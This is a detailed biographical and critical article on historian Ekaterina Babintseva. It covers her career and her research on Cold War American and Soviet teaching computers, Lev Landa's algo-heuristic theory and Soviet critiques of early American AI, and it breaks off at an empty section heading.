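# Ekaterina Babintseva, historian of Cold War computing and the sciences of mind

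## Who is Ekaterina Babintseva, and how did her career develop?

Ekaterina Babintseva is a historian of science and technology at Purdue University in Indiana. She studies how computing and the sciences of the mind, especially psychology, shaped each other in the twentieth century, and most of her work compares the United States with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In *Learning With Machines*, a short essay from October 2020, she named the two questions behind her research. One is how cybernetics and artificial intelligence (AI) led to new ways of understanding the human mind and its creative abilities. The other is how ideas about minds and computers travelled between countries with different politics, economies and ideologies.

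Her work uses a few technical terms from the period, including cybernetics, the mid-century study of control, feedback and communication in machines, living things and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener defined it as "the science of control and communication in the animal and the machine". History News Network gives the examples of a human body that sweats or shivers to regulate its temperature and a robot vacuum cleaner that changes direction after hitting a wall. Both use information about their surroundings to correct what they do. In the Soviet Union, the word also covered computing and the use of mathematics in other sciences.

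An algorithm is a set of steps that fully determines how to solve a problem. Long multiplication is an algorithm because anyone who follows the steps will get the answer. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides the search for a solution without guaranteeing one, such as a chess player's habit of looking first at moves that give check. Heuristic programming, an early approach to AI, used such rules in programs that manipulate symbols. The rules reduce the number of options a program tests, because testing every option would usually take far too long.

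In much of her work, Babintseva argues that pedagogical computing, the effort to build computers that would teach students in place of human instructors, was not peripheral to the history of AI. The University of Minnesota's *Ekaterina Babintseva*, a profile from its Charles Babbage Institute, explains that to build such a machine, researchers first had to translate the mechanisms of human thought into terms a computer could handle, and in doing so they contributed to early AI.

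### Training and posts

Babintseva began her graduate work at the University of Pennsylvania, where she held a Benjamin Franklin Fellowship from 2013 to 2018. She received her PhD in History and Sociology of Science in May 2020, advised by the historian M. Susan Lindee. Her dissertation, *Cyberdreams Of The Information Age* (2020), follows PLATO, a teaching computer that the University of Illinois began building in 1960, and Soviet projects to build something comparable.

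The talks listed in Babintseva's 2022 CV suggest how the project grew. Her first conference paper on the subject, in Singapore in June 2016, dealt with PLATO alone. In 2017 she turned to the Soviet side, with papers on American influence on the Soviet psychology of learning and on cooperation between the two countries in computer-based education. "Creativity" first appeared in her titles that October, and "artificial intelligence" only in May 2019, at a Columbia University meeting on the history of AI. The dissertation's abstract, a year later, still does not use the phrase, referring instead to learning, creativity and formal systems of cognition. The October 2020 essay mentions AI in its first sentence. The machines and people she studied had hardly changed, so she seems to have changed how she framed the material and whom she addressed with it.

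From 2020 to 2022 she was the Hixon-Riggs Early Career Fellow in Science and Technology Studies at Harvey Mudd College in California. Harvey Mudd College's *Babintseva Studies Minds and Computers* describes the fellowship as a junior postdoctoral post for scholars from varied disciplines whose projects examine the social dimensions of science and technology. She taught Data and Society in the autumn and Human and Artificial Minds in the spring, each twice, and in 2021 organized a faculty reading group on algorithmic rationality. Earlier, as a graduate student at Pennsylvania, she had assisted on courses in bioethics, comparative medicine, American business history and the history of science and war, and in the summer of 2018 had taught her own course on the information age.

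She joined Purdue's history department as an assistant professor in 2022. Her CV lists two other posts from that year as declined. One was a research assistant professorship until 2027 in Stanford's history department and Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The other was a postdoctoral fellowship until 2026 at the Polonsky Academy of the Van Leer Jerusalem Institute.

Purdue University's history department has several historians working on subjects close to hers. Its AI research page groups her with Kathryn Maxson Jones, who works on the history of neurobiology, Zachary Loeb, who is writing about the Y2K computer scare, and Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who is writing a history of machine learning. She is also listed at CERIAS, the university's information-security centre, whose page *Ekaterina Babintseva* gives her research areas as AI, machine learning, and human sciences and computing.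 She has also spoken on subjects outside the Cold War classroom. nanoHUB's *Computers in Space* is a recording of her talk on transistors in the age of the Apollo programme, and in 2026 she presented at a congressional briefing on the history of AI, privacy and security.

According to the Minnesota profile, Babintseva has her students ask who has historically benefited from data collection, whose data the collectors mostly sought, and "What kind of intelligence have artificial intelligence projects historically imitated?" The last question comes directly from her research.

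### Fellowships

A series of small and medium-sized awards paid for her research, which depended on archives in several cities. In 2016 she received a grant from the Arthur L. Norberg Travel Fund of the Charles Babbage Institute, an archive and research centre for the history of computing. The grant led to a four-page essay for the institute's newsletter on computer-based education in the two countries. In 2017–18 she held the institute's Adelle and Erwin Tomash Fellowship in the History of Information Technology, alongside a dissertation research fellowship from her own university. The Consortium for the History of Science, Technology, and Medicine gave her a dissertation fellowship for 2018–19, and she spent the last year before her degree as a William Helfand Fellow at Pennsylvania.

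She received two more awards in 2021, when she was already at Harvey Mudd and turning her dissertation into a book. One was a postdoctoral fellowship from the Linda Hall Library, a science and engineering library in Kansas City. The other came from the History Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists.

The records conflict on two other funders. Her Purdue University faculty profile, *Ekaterina Babintseva*, lists the National Academy of Education and the History Center of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) among her funders. Her 2022 CV, however, says she declined the academy's dissertation completion fellowship for 2018–19 and the IEEE fellowship for both 2017–18 and 2018–19. She held another award for the same stage of work in both years, which would be an ordinary reason to decline. The profile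 may count awards she declined, or either body may have supported her after the CV was current. The profile also names the Isaac Newton Institute for the Mathematical Sciences in Cambridge, and Purdue's AI research page names the Ann Johnson Institute for the History of Science, Technology, and Society. Neither is on the 2022 CV, so that support probably came later.

### Scholarly networks

The group she has worked with longest is SIGCIS, the Society for the History of Technology's Special Interest Group for Computing, Information, and Society. It dates from the mid-1980s and is the leading international group for historians of information technology. It holds regular meetings and awards prizes for the best book and best article on the history of computing. At its Philadelphia conference in October 2017, Babintseva gave a paper on the psychology of thinking and computer-based education in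 the Soviet Union. Her CV lists another paper, on AI in late Soviet socialism, for New Orleans in November 2022.

She has since moved from giving papers at the meetings to helping organize them. *In three weeks* (Vidan, 2025) lists her on the five-person organizing committee for "Power Surge", the September 2025 conference, held online across several time zones. That year the committee also launched a mentoring programme in which four senior scholars worked through manuscripts with six graduate students. Babintseva was again on the committee for the 2026 meeting, "Known Error", held at the University of California, Berkeley, on 17 and 18 June. Its theme was past technological missteps and what they imply for the future, and it drew more than fifty papers. She also chaired a closing session, "Domestic Data", with papers on disability databases in urban India, computer repair and the Indian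 state, and encrypted communications in Cold War South Korea.

She was probably working at Purdue University by then, though sources differ. Jeffrey Yost's report on the meeting, the University of Minnesota's *A Sublime SIGCIS Meeting in Berkeley (SIGCIS 2026)* (2026), places her in the history department at Carnegie Mellon University. The organizers' notice from a month earlier, Vidan's *Last Call* (2026), has her at Purdue, and Purdue's *History Directory* lists her as an assistant professor. Yost's report may contain a mistake, or it may be early news of a move not yet shown in the Purdue directory.

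Outside SIGCIS, she has taken part in efforts to write a history of AI that is not only American. In December 2020 she spoke about AI developments across national contexts at the University of Cambridge's Mellon Sawyer Seminar on the history of AI. A year later she gave an invited talk on AI in late socialism at a Munich event, "AI in Flux". She has also presented her research to non-historians. In August 2019 she discussed the work of Lev Landa, the Soviet psychologist at the centre of most of her articles, at a cognitive science conference in Hungary on heuristics.

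In 2018 she was a consultant to the Cybernetics Thought Collective, a portal project on the history of cybernetics. The participating institutions were the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the American Philosophical Society, the British Library and the archives of the University of Illinois, where PLATO was developed.

### Publications and book projects

Babintseva has published only a few works, on an unusually narrow range of topics. After the 2016 newsletter essay and her dissertation, she published "'Overtake and Surpass': Soviet Algorithmic Thinking as a Reinvention of Western Theories", a chapter in *Cold War Social Science* (Palgrave Macmillan, 2021), edited by Mark Solovey and Christian Dayé. The chapter concerns Soviet research on programmed instruction, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner's method of teaching in small units, each of which the student must answer correctly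 before going on. Babintseva examines what Landa borrowed from Western work and how he adapted it to Soviet conditions.

Babintseva published a second chapter, "Engineering the Lay Mind: Lev Landa's Algo-Heuristic Theory and Artificial Intelligence", in 2022 in *Abstractions and Embodiments*, which Janet Abbate and Stephanie Dick edited for Johns Hopkins University Press. Landa's theory classifies problems, and the mental procedures suited to each, from fully rule-governed to creative. In July 2022, according to the bibliography IsisCB, the journal *Technology and Culture* published her review of *The Power of Systems*, Eglė Rindzevičiūtė's book on the policy sciences in the Cold War. Babintseva had already used that book in her 2020 essay as a source for the idea that both superpowers expected automation to shrink the working class and spread intellectual labour.

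Babintseva's most recent article on the Purdue list is *Rules of Creative Thinking* (2023), which treats Landa's theory as a way of making creative thinking available to ordinary people through rules. It appeared in *BJHS Themes*, a journal of the British Society for the History of Science, in an issue on histories of AI. Her 2022 CV lists "The Mind for the Computer Age", a piece on much the same subject, as under review at the society's main journal. It may be an earlier version of the 2023 article.

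All three of these publications are about Landa and the Soviet side. Her detailed history of PLATO, the American half of her comparison, is mainly in her dissertation and conference papers. She planned to submit an article on PLATO, "Programmed Minds", to *Technology and Culture* in autumn 2022, but Purdue's publication list does not include it. Her full account of PLATO will probably not be in print until her book is published.

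That book has had three titles. It is *Cyberdreams of the Information Age* in the dissertation, the 2022 CV and the Minnesota profile, *Making Up Minds* on Purdue's AI research page, and *Learning with Machines in the Cold War United States and the Soviet Union* in the 2020 essay and the Purdue faculty profile. The third title is also the subtitle of the other two versions. Under each title, the book is described as a study of American and Soviet teaching computers and their part in early AI. The faculty profile, which lists her office hours for autumn 2025, describes her as "currently finishing" the manuscript. Neither it nor the AI research page names a publisher or a publication date.

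Babintseva's second book, a history of machine translation tentatively titled *From Machine Translation to Culture Debates*, is at a much earlier stage. In the 1950s, both superpowers generously funded laboratories where linguists and computer scientists tried to automate the translation of written texts. According to the Minnesota profile, the story is interesting because linguists and translators attend to the slightest differences between languages and mentalities, while computer scientists look for universals that hold across cultures and contexts. Babintseva plans to trace how researchers on both sides of the Cold War argued over whether a machine could have access to human language at all.

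The project applies the first book's method to language instead of learning. It again examines how engineers try to restate a human ability in terms a computer can use, and compares the American and Soviet sides. None of her listed publications or talks deals with machine translation yet, and her current Purdue profile mentions only the first book.

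## What does she argue about American and Soviet teaching computers?

In her dissertation and the book she is developing from it, Babintseva argues that the United States and the Soviet Union came to share a view of the human mind despite their rivalry. She writes in her 2020 essay that both countries treated the mind in the 1960s and 1970s as an economic resource that computers could help develop. In the dissertation, she also claims that pedagogical computing contributed to early AI.

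Babintseva's argument about AI depends partly on where the research happened. In a report on her 2018–19 dissertation fellowship, she suggested that educational institutions gave computer scientists unique facilities for studying learning, modelling it and testing the models. She drew on the historian Michael Mahoney's idea that all software is a model of some part of the world, so teaching software is a model of learning. She added that some of this software later helped researchers design expert systems, the programs that dominated AI in the 1980s and tried to imitate how specialists solve problems. She does not name the software or the expert systems in the report, so this part of the thesis is hard to assess. The current description of the book, on her Purdue University profile, does not mention expert systems and refers more generally to contributions to "computer automation of reason".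 In *Rules of Creative Thinking*, she gives far more detail about influence in the other direction, from AI to the psychology of teaching.

### The demand for intellectual work

Babintseva traces the shared view of the mind partly to the theory of the scientific-technical revolution, according to which automation would shrink the working class and spread intellectual labour. Both countries took up the theory after the Second World War, and it gave governments that accepted it a practical reason to care how well their citizens could think.

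The Soviet leadership adopted the theory early. In *Rules of Creative Thinking*, Babintseva traces it from a 1956 five-year plan to the Party Congress of 1966, where Leonid Brezhnev called science "the major productive source". The Party then set out to make ten years of secondary education compulsory nationwide by 1970. In 1971 the Academy of Pedagogical Sciences, the main Soviet research institute for psychology and education, called for schools to stop being a "warehouse of ready-made facts" and teach scientific reasoning instead. To match these aims, Soviet educators defined creativity as solving unfamiliar problems and reasoning independently, in the service of automation.

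Boretska (2025), in *Discursive Strategies of the Soviet Union in Legitimating the Western "Borrowing"*, finds a similar pattern without starting from the scientific-technical revolution. Both countries overhauled education in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The US Congress passed the National Defense Education Act to strengthen science, mathematics and foreign language teaching, while Nikita Khrushchev's reform added compulsory vocational training and specialized schools for mathematics and the exact sciences. Boretska concludes that both states were using schools to expand their human capital, which gives Babintseva's premise some independent support.

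The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith noticed the resemblance at the time and concluded that the two economies were converging. Both had large corporations that needed similar management techniques and depended on educated workers for growth. "Convergence" is a subject heading of Babintseva's dissertation, and Galbraith's claim helps her explain why two hostile governments might have wanted the same kind of thinker.

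### PLATO and Inquiry

Babintseva links the first two versions of PLATO, built in 1960 and 1962, to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains people by their observable responses to their surroundings. Skinner, one of the most prominent American behaviourists, saw teaching as a way of engineering correct behaviour.

The developers' own account fits this description. In *The Uses of PLATO*, Bitzer, Lyman and Easley (1965) describe a "tutorial logic" that took students through a fixed sequence of pages on a television screen. A student typed an answer, pressed a "judge" button and saw "OK" or "NO". Students could not continue until every answer on the page was correct, though a "help" button led to extra explanations and questions. In early trials, most of them with ten to twelve students, test scores did not differ significantly between PLATO and ordinary classes, but the PLATO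 students spent significantly less time on the material.

By the mid-1960s, according to historians on whom Babintseva draws, American scientists and the wider public had come to see behaviourism as totalitarian in its view of human beings. Cognitive psychology, which replaced it, studied the mind itself and described it as naturally independent and creative, qualities Americans associated with democratic citizens. Babintseva argues that the PLATO group tried to adapt by writing Inquiry, a set of logical operations for lessons in which students would discover things for themselves.

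One such lesson simulated a hospital patient for student nurses. To learn how nitroglycerine affects the heart rate, a student did not type a question but entered code numbers for a series of choices: return the patient to the original state, give drugs, select nitroglycerine, check the patient's condition, vital signs, pulse rate. The computer then displayed the pulse, and she could keep experimenting until she was confident about the treatment. The 1965 version of PLATO allowed 96 options at each of 64 choice points, but Bitzer and colleagues wrote that students could ask questions only "within a given range of possibilities".

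A lesson for schoolchildren had tighter limits. In *REPLAB*, Bitzer, Lyman and Suchman (1965) describe how children watched a film of a two-metal strip bending as someone heated and cooled it. They could then repeat the experiment with other metals or liquids, look up properties such as melting points, and answer thirty-two multiple-choice questions. The last eight were about explanations, such as why the strip bent, but the children still had to pick one from a list. The developers emphasized that pupils were free to gather data at their own pace and in their own order. The lesson's author had fixed the questions in advance, choosing ones that children had often asked in ordinary classes.

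Babintseva calls the result rule-bound creativity, which has slight autonomy but depends mostly on logical rules. She connects it to what historians call Cold War rationality. From the 1940s to the 1970s, many American economists, military strategists and computer scientists came to believe that logical rules could capture human reason, and that computers could follow them better than people. In *Rules of Creative Thinking* she also draws on a comparison with Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", in which scientists solve puzzles without questioning the framework that produced them. A student nurse, for example, could find out what a drug did to the simulated patient but could not challenge the program's assumptions about how patients respond.

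The 1965 reports support Babintseva's description of the lessons better than her explanation for them. The menus may have reflected the limits of computers at the time more than a theory of reason. The tutorial program treated any typed question as a wrong answer. The developers defended the menus on practical grounds, saying that young children adapted to them easily and that students usually entered coded questions faster than they could type them in English. One mathematics program fits the idea of rule-bound creativity more closely. It stored no correct solutions, so students could take any route through a problem, and it marked an error only when a step broke a rule of logic. A later version let students set their own problems.

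The dates also complicate Babintseva's account. The developers first wrote REPLAB in 1963 for PLATO II, one of the two versions that she associates with behaviourism, and the US Office of Education had supported research on inquiry training at Illinois since 1959. The group also kept improving the tutorial program and was using it for university credit courses in 1965. Babintseva may still be right that the developers were adapting to a change in psychology, but they kept the older style of teaching when they added Inquiry.

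### Skinner's method without behaviourism

Soviet psychologists and engineers regarded PLATO as the model of a teaching computer. Babintseva's dissertation covers Soviet projects from 1959 to 1980 that belonged to the Academy of Pedagogical Sciences and the Council on Cybernetics, a coordinating body within the Academy of Sciences. Researchers there worked on the theory of problem solving while they struggled with the hardware.

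Soviet researchers had access to technical information about American teaching machines. In 1962, Boretska reports, a military engineering academy in Kyiv published a volume of translations on teaching machines that included work by Skinner and details of PLATO from an American engineering journal.

Soviet scholars liked the promise of rational, controllable instruction in Skinner's teaching method, but Babintseva gives three reasons why they could not accept the behaviourism behind it. It blurred the line between human thinking and basic reflexes, it ignored the influence of society on behaviour and learning, and it made the self entirely dependent on external conditions.

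Soviet researchers therefore kept programmed instruction and made cybernetics its organizing theory. Both involved feedback and control, so researchers could use cybernetics to describe the loop of answer and correction without Skinner's account of human nature. In a note to her 2021 chapter, "Overtake and Surpass", Babintseva calls it "quite peculiar" that Soviet scholars preferred to compare people with computers rather than animals.

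The new theory changed what the lessons were for. Soviet programmed instruction was more concerned with rational methods of solving problems than with specific knowledge. Landa's work on Russian grammar, published in 1962, is a good example. In one common exercise, students had to assign sentences to one of five syntactic types. Landa measured the uncertainty they faced with a formula from the American mathematician Claude Shannon:

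H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Each p is the probability of one possible outcome. If all five types were equally likely, H would be about 2.3 bits. A yes-or-no question can remove at most one bit on average. A good procedure reduces the uncertainty in as few steps as possible. Landa calculated how likely each grammatical feature was and concluded that students should first check whether the sentence had a subject.

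The 2021 chapter treats such work as a reinvention of Western theories. It includes bounded rationality, the view that people reason with limited information and limited mental capacity, among Landa's American borrowings. Much of what replaced behaviourism was therefore also American. Behaviourism was politically unacceptable, whereas Soviet cyberneticians had already made the replacement theories respectable.

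Boretska is more sceptical of the objections to behaviourism, treating them as a way to justify using a foreign method. Soviet critics kept describing American psychologists as behaviourists long after many had turned to studying the mind, because the contrast made Soviet psychology look more humane. Others argued that programmed instruction came from centuries of educational thought and had never needed behaviourism. In *Soviet psychologist turned American educational entrepreneur*, Boretska also finds that the training Landa later sold in New York closely resembled Skinner's original, except that students now learned the algorithm itself as an ideal pattern of thought. If so, the Soviet reinvention changed the theory and purpose of programmed instruction more than its format.

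In the abstract of her 2018 conference paper *Creativity for the Information Age*, Babintseva writes that by the early 1970s researchers at the academy's programmed-instruction laboratory had found algorithms too rigid to describe how people solve problems. Psychologists elsewhere in Moscow turned to heuristic programs instead.

### How far the comparison holds

The American system PLATO had twenty student stations in 1965 and, by 1976, more than 900 terminals across the United States and abroad, according to Hinton's *Modern 'Plato' gives individual lessons to 900*. Babintseva describes nothing on this scale in the Soviet Union. Her 2021 chapter cites many letters about attempts to build and use teaching computers in different parts of the country, so the Soviet effort was not purely theoretical. But she reports that Landa's later algo-heuristic theory, which he developed to teach creative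 thinking, found practical use only in the United States. The comparison is therefore good evidence of what each side wanted from education, but much weaker evidence of what Soviet students experienced.

Babintseva points out that military money was central to American research on cybernetics and computing, whereas Soviet work on formalizing creative thinking took place outside the military. PLATO fits the American pattern. The US Army, Navy and Air Force supported it, as did the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and the laboratory that built it had done classified work earlier in the Cold War, according to the university's Grainger College of Engineering. Babintseva also found relevant grant programmes in the records of two non-military American funders, the National Science Foundation and the Ford Foundation.

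The Soviet half of Babintseva's contrast holds for creative thinking but not for teaching machines in general, where the two countries were more alike than she suggests. Boretska shows that Soviet military journals were reporting on American training devices in the 1950s, before education journals did. The Kyiv academy that translated the material on PLATO also built teaching machines and prepared to convert its own courses to programmed instruction. An admiral, Aksel Berg, directed the Council on Cybernetics and promoted the method nationally.

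Borrowing is a more serious problem for the convergence argument. Soviet researchers were reading about PLATO by 1962 and building on Skinner and Shannon, so the two sides may have resembled each other because one copied the other rather than because their economies had similar needs. Babintseva answers that ideas moved in both directions through Cold War institutions. Her evidence for movement towards the United States is mostly later. English editions of Landa's books appeared there in 1974 and 1976, and the American psychologist Robert Gagné reviewed one of them. Still, borrowing and convergence are compatible, since a similar need for trained minds would help explain why Soviet officials thought American methods were worth the political trouble of adapting them.

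Babintseva accounts for these differences by claiming only a limited similarity between the two countries. Her dissertation's abstract refers to the "divergent beliefs" about the mind, learning and computation that developers built into their machines. In *Rules of Creative Thinking*, she adds that creative thinking had to serve the state in the Soviet Union and corporate needs in the United States. The Minnesota profile of her is less precise, and describes ideal minds as serving the state in both countries. Her most defensible claim is that both sides saw a good thinker as someone who could solve new problems without questioning the goals behind them. Differences in hardware and funding barely weaken that claim. It also fits the fact that both countries turned against behaviourism partly because it left people too little independence, although the Americans objected in the name of democracy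 and the Soviets in the name of socialism.

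## Why did Soviet psychologists think American AI misdescribed creative thinking?

Soviet psychologists objected that American programs searched through options already defined by fixed rules, whereas a person facing a new problem must first work out what the options are. In *Rules of Creative Thinking*, Babintseva traces this objection in the work of two colleagues at the Council on Cybernetics. Veniamin Pushkin, who studied how people operate complex equipment, tried to support it with experiments, and Lev Landa used it in a theory of teaching. They mainly criticized the Logic Theory Machine (also called the Logic Theorist), which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon designed to prove theorems in logic.

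### How the Logic Theory Machine searched

The program could work backwards from the theorem it had to prove. If the goal was a statement B, it could look for an axiom or an earlier theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A instead. This sub-problem might lead to others, and the possibilities formed a tree with the original theorem at its root. The program had a proof when one branch reached an axiom or an earlier theorem.

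Such trees grow very quickly. If ten steps are possible at every point, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps. A rule of thumb that reduces the ten steps to three leaves only 243. The Logic Theory Machine used such heuristics to avoid unpromising branches, at the risk of missing a proof. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics.

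Babintseva dates Newell and Simon's work on the program at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to 1958, about two years too late. Newell and Simon's *The Logic Theory Machine*, a report dated 12 July 1956, already describes the program. The mistake does not affect her argument, since Pushkin's criticisms date from the 1960s.

Pushkin was more concerned with the program's supposed resemblance to people. The abstract of *The Logic Theory Machine* describes the program's heuristics as similar to those "observed in human problem-solving activity". Newell had some reason to make the comparison. He had taken classes at Stanford with the mathematician George Pólya, whose textbook *How to Solve It* taught students to look for analogies and work backwards from a result. But Pólya's advice was very hard to turn into code, and Simon eventually admitted that he and Newell had never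 managed it.

### Pushkin's chess players

Pushkin thought that Newell and Simon had modeled the mind without doing experiments on it. They had collected "thinking-aloud" protocols, in which people described their reasoning as they solved mathematical problems, but he considered these insufficient. In a 1963 article with D. N. Zavalishina, he argued that psychologists had to discover the laws of thought experimentally before anyone could write a program that imitated thought.

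The Americans partly agreed. By 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw were presenting the program as a theory of human problem solving, and they acknowledged that the available data allowed only qualitative comparisons. More precise tests would need new experiments. Simon later applied for a grant to buy a camera to track people's eye movements, though it is unclear whether any experiments followed.

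Pushkin became interested in problem solving through studying railway and airport dispatchers, who have to keep traffic moving and usually have no ready-made procedure to follow. He believed that chess players used the same mental processes to choose a move. In the first half of the 1960s, he filmed players' eyes as they searched for a winning combination, and found that the players looked back and forth between the pieces they considered relevant.

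From this he concluded that a player identifies the important pieces, works out how they relate and so builds "a dynamic information-processing model of the external world". On this account, the player first widens the search and then deals with many possible solutions at once, whereas the Logic Theory Machine narrowed the search and tested possibilities one at a time.

Eye tracking records where people look, in what order and for how long. Pushkin's films are therefore reasonable evidence that his players paid attention to relations between pieces, but much weaker evidence that they were not searching. Someone testing one move after another would also keep looking at the same few pieces, because most promising moves involve them. A camera also cannot show whether a player is considering several solutions at once. To distinguish between the two theories, Pushkin would have needed to predict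 how a searching player's eyes would move and compare that prediction with his films.

Babintseva reports no such comparison and does not give the number of players. She treats the experiments as part of the history of an idea, without judging how well they support it. Pushkin was also using chess players to criticize a program that proved theorems, which is a different kind of task. A chess player can see every piece on the board, while someone proving a theorem may have to think of intermediate steps that the problem doesn't mention.

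Pushkin still hoped that programmers could formalize how the mind connects the parts of a problem. He saw promise in the work of two Soviet mathematicians, Dmitry Pospelov and Yurii Klykov, who modelled a system as many parts that exchange information in several directions, instead of as a hierarchy of problems and sub-problems. Pushkin called their approach "considerably closer to the real process of problem-solving in man", but he did not think it captured human thought completely.

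Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* describes the alternative Pushkin and Pospelov proposed in their 1972 book, *Thinking and Automata*. It was a design for a problem-solving machine called the giromat, a name from a Stanisław Lem novel. They compared Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver to someone in a maze who has to pick the best available turning at each junction. They argued that real problems rarely come with the maze already built, so the giromat was supposed to store a model of its surroundings and build the maze itself.

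A more accurate account of human thinking does not necessarily lead to a better machine. Kirtchik gives two examples from Soviet computer chess. Kaissa, a program from Moscow's Institute of Control Sciences, became world champion among chess programs without imitating human players. Members of the Soviet AI programme classed it as operations research, the mathematical study of planning and decisions, rather than AI. The grandmaster Mikhail Botvinnik spent decades trying to build a program based on a study of how a chess player thinks. He had government support and a team of mathematicians, but never produced a fully functional, competitive program.

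### Explanations for the Soviet objection

Babintseva herself explains the criticism mainly by Pushkin's profession and the institutions around him. He was an experimental psychologist who distrusted theories of the mind without experiments, and he worked when the Soviet state wanted to know how people would operate automated systems.

In a footnote, she also mentions a suggestion by Slava Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet cybernetics, that the lack of political and economic choice in the Soviet Union could have shaped Pushkin's model. On this view, Americans associated freedom with choice and so described thinking as choosing between options, while Soviet researchers had less reason to do so.

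Kirtchik thinks such explanations can be misleading, because Soviet writers contrasted creativity with mechanical activity, not with freedom of choice. These writers objected to comparing people with machines. They repeatedly argued that computers could only reproduce existing patterns, and that human thought came from the shared activity of many generations, so nobody could explain it by looking at a single brain.

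The Soviet science fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov turned this scepticism into a short story in 1961. In "Game", 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium pass ones and zeros to each other according to fixed instructions. Hours later they learn that they have translated a Portuguese phrase into Russian without knowing it. The organizer concludes that a computer made of unthinking parts cannot think either. This objection is broader than Pushkin's criticism of how a particular kind of program solved problems, because it would apply to the giromat as much as to the Logic Theory Machine.

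Gerovitch's suggestion doesn't easily explain Kaissa, whose programmers also lived without much political or economic choice but wrote a program that worked through combinations of moves. Pushkin's idea wasn't uniquely Soviet either. The gestalt psychologists, whose school began in Germany, had already made a similar argument that solving a problem often means seeing its structure differently. Soviet conditions may still have made the idea more attractive.

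Soviet researchers are also unlikely to have rejected the American account simply because the official philosophy, dialectical materialism, required it. In a Cold War report, the CIA judged that the "strictures of dialectical materialist dogma" were not inhibiting AI research, citing the wide range of views that prominent scientists were publishing. Philosophy could still influence what researchers found plausible, as Kirtchik argues. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, for example, defended the scientific modelling of the mind against philosophers who thought it impossible, but described himself as "a big sceptic" in practice about whether machines could think.

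Kirtchik mostly studies the influence of Pushkin's ideas on control. Pospelov used Pushkin's research on railway dispatchers to develop "situational management", a way of running systems such as seaports and cities that are too complex to describe with a complete set of formal rules. Babintseva studies the influence of the same ideas on education, where Landa wanted to improve human thinking directly. Kirtchik cites Babintseva's 2022 chapter, "Engineering the Lay Mind", on the Soviet distinction between creative and mechanical work.

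### Landa's four types of problem

Landa (1927–1999) headed the Laboratory of Programmed Instruction in Moscow from 1962 to 1976, according to the slides for Babintseva's 2019 talk *Creative Thinking Control* at the heuristics conference in Hungary. His 1955 dissertation examined how seventh- and eighth-grade students proved geometry theorems. He argued that people usually pay attention to what they are thinking about and ignore the operations their minds perform on it. Landa wanted to write precise instructions for people, as Newell and Simon had done for a computer.

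His algo-heuristic theory (AHT) sorts problems by how much the solver has to discover.

| Type of problem | What the solver has to do | What Landa's instructions provide |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Follow a known procedure | Every step |
| Semi-algorithmic | Search by trial and error among known kinds of solution | Ways to reduce the number of options; solutions are correct but may differ |
| Semi-heuristic | Find a new area in which to search, with help from past experience | Partial guidance |
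| Heuristic | Find a new area in which to search without that experience | Hints that may not lead to a solution |

Babintseva traces Landa's algorithmic and semi-algorithmic types to Newell and Simon's model, and his other two types to Pushkin's. Landa accepted the American account of problem solving, but only for less creative problems. He called Newell and Simon's heuristic programs "incomplete algorithms" because they determined so much of the process.

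Finding the common denominator of two numbers is an algorithmic problem. A student who follows the instructions correctly does not need to choose between alternatives. Landa's grammar exercises are also algorithmic, and he used Shannon's formula to choose which question students should ask first.

The following numbers are an illustration, not Landa's data. With five equally likely sentence types, the student starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no question that separates two types from the other three removes, on average:

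−(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6) = 0.97 bits

This leaves 1.35 bits. A question that separates one type from the other four removes only 0.72 bits and leaves 1.60. The student should therefore begin with the more even split.

*Rules of Creative Thinking* is less clear on this point. Babintseva writes that students had to check for a subject first because a simple sentence was most likely to have one. But a high probability is not a good reason to ask a question first, because the best first question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. If 95 percent of sentences had a subject, checking for one would remove only about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. Landa presumably considered how the presence of a subject divided the five types, a step Babintseva's summary omits.

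Shannon's measure also requires a complete list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Landa's example of a heuristic problem has no such list. The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker had taken the problem from Mark Twain in 1926. In it, Huckleberry Finn, dressed as a girl, enters a stranger's cabin. The woman there becomes suspicious when he reacts oddly to his false name and cannot thread a needle. The solver must work out what she should do to find out whether he is a boy.

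Landa answered that she first has to think of a suitable kind of situation, which could be an ordinary one in which boys and girls behave differently or an unusual one that would make a boy give himself away. Only then can she choose a test. In Twain's novel, she throws a lump of lead into Huck's lap and he claps his knees together to catch it, as someone used to wearing trousers would. Babintseva points out that the example depends on ideas about gender that many people now reject. It also shows that Landa's categories depend on the solver, since the problem would be semi-heuristic for a woman who had already exposed someone in disguise.

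A defender of Newell and Simon could reply that the woman is still searching a tree, with kinds of situation on the upper branches and particular tests on the lower ones. Landa would say that she has to find the upper branches herself, because the problem does not give them to her. They would then disagree about whether finding them is a search through a larger set of possibilities or a different kind of thinking. Landa thought it was a different kind, but neither his example nor Pushkin's films can show whether he was right.

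Landa thought teachers could help by giving students rules. For geometry proofs, students should separate what they know from what they need to prove, draw the obvious conclusions and ask which properties would be sufficient for a proof. If the diagram does not contain the figure they need, they should construct it. For example, a diagram of an isosceles triangle contains only one triangle, but a student who has to prove that two of its angles are equal can draw a line from the top corner to the midpoint of the base. This creates two triangles with matching sides, and the proof follows easily. Landa's rule prompts the student to add something without specifying which line to draw.

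Landa wrote his algorithms in the notation of mathematical logic but left his heuristics in ordinary language, as Pólya had done. This makes Pushkin's influence on the heuristics hard to isolate. Landa said he agreed with Pushkin's theory of creative thinking, but advice such as "recall a similar problem" could just as easily have come from Pólya. The Soviet and American researchers disagreed more about what happens in the mind than about how to advise a student who is stuck.

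### Thick rules and office clerks

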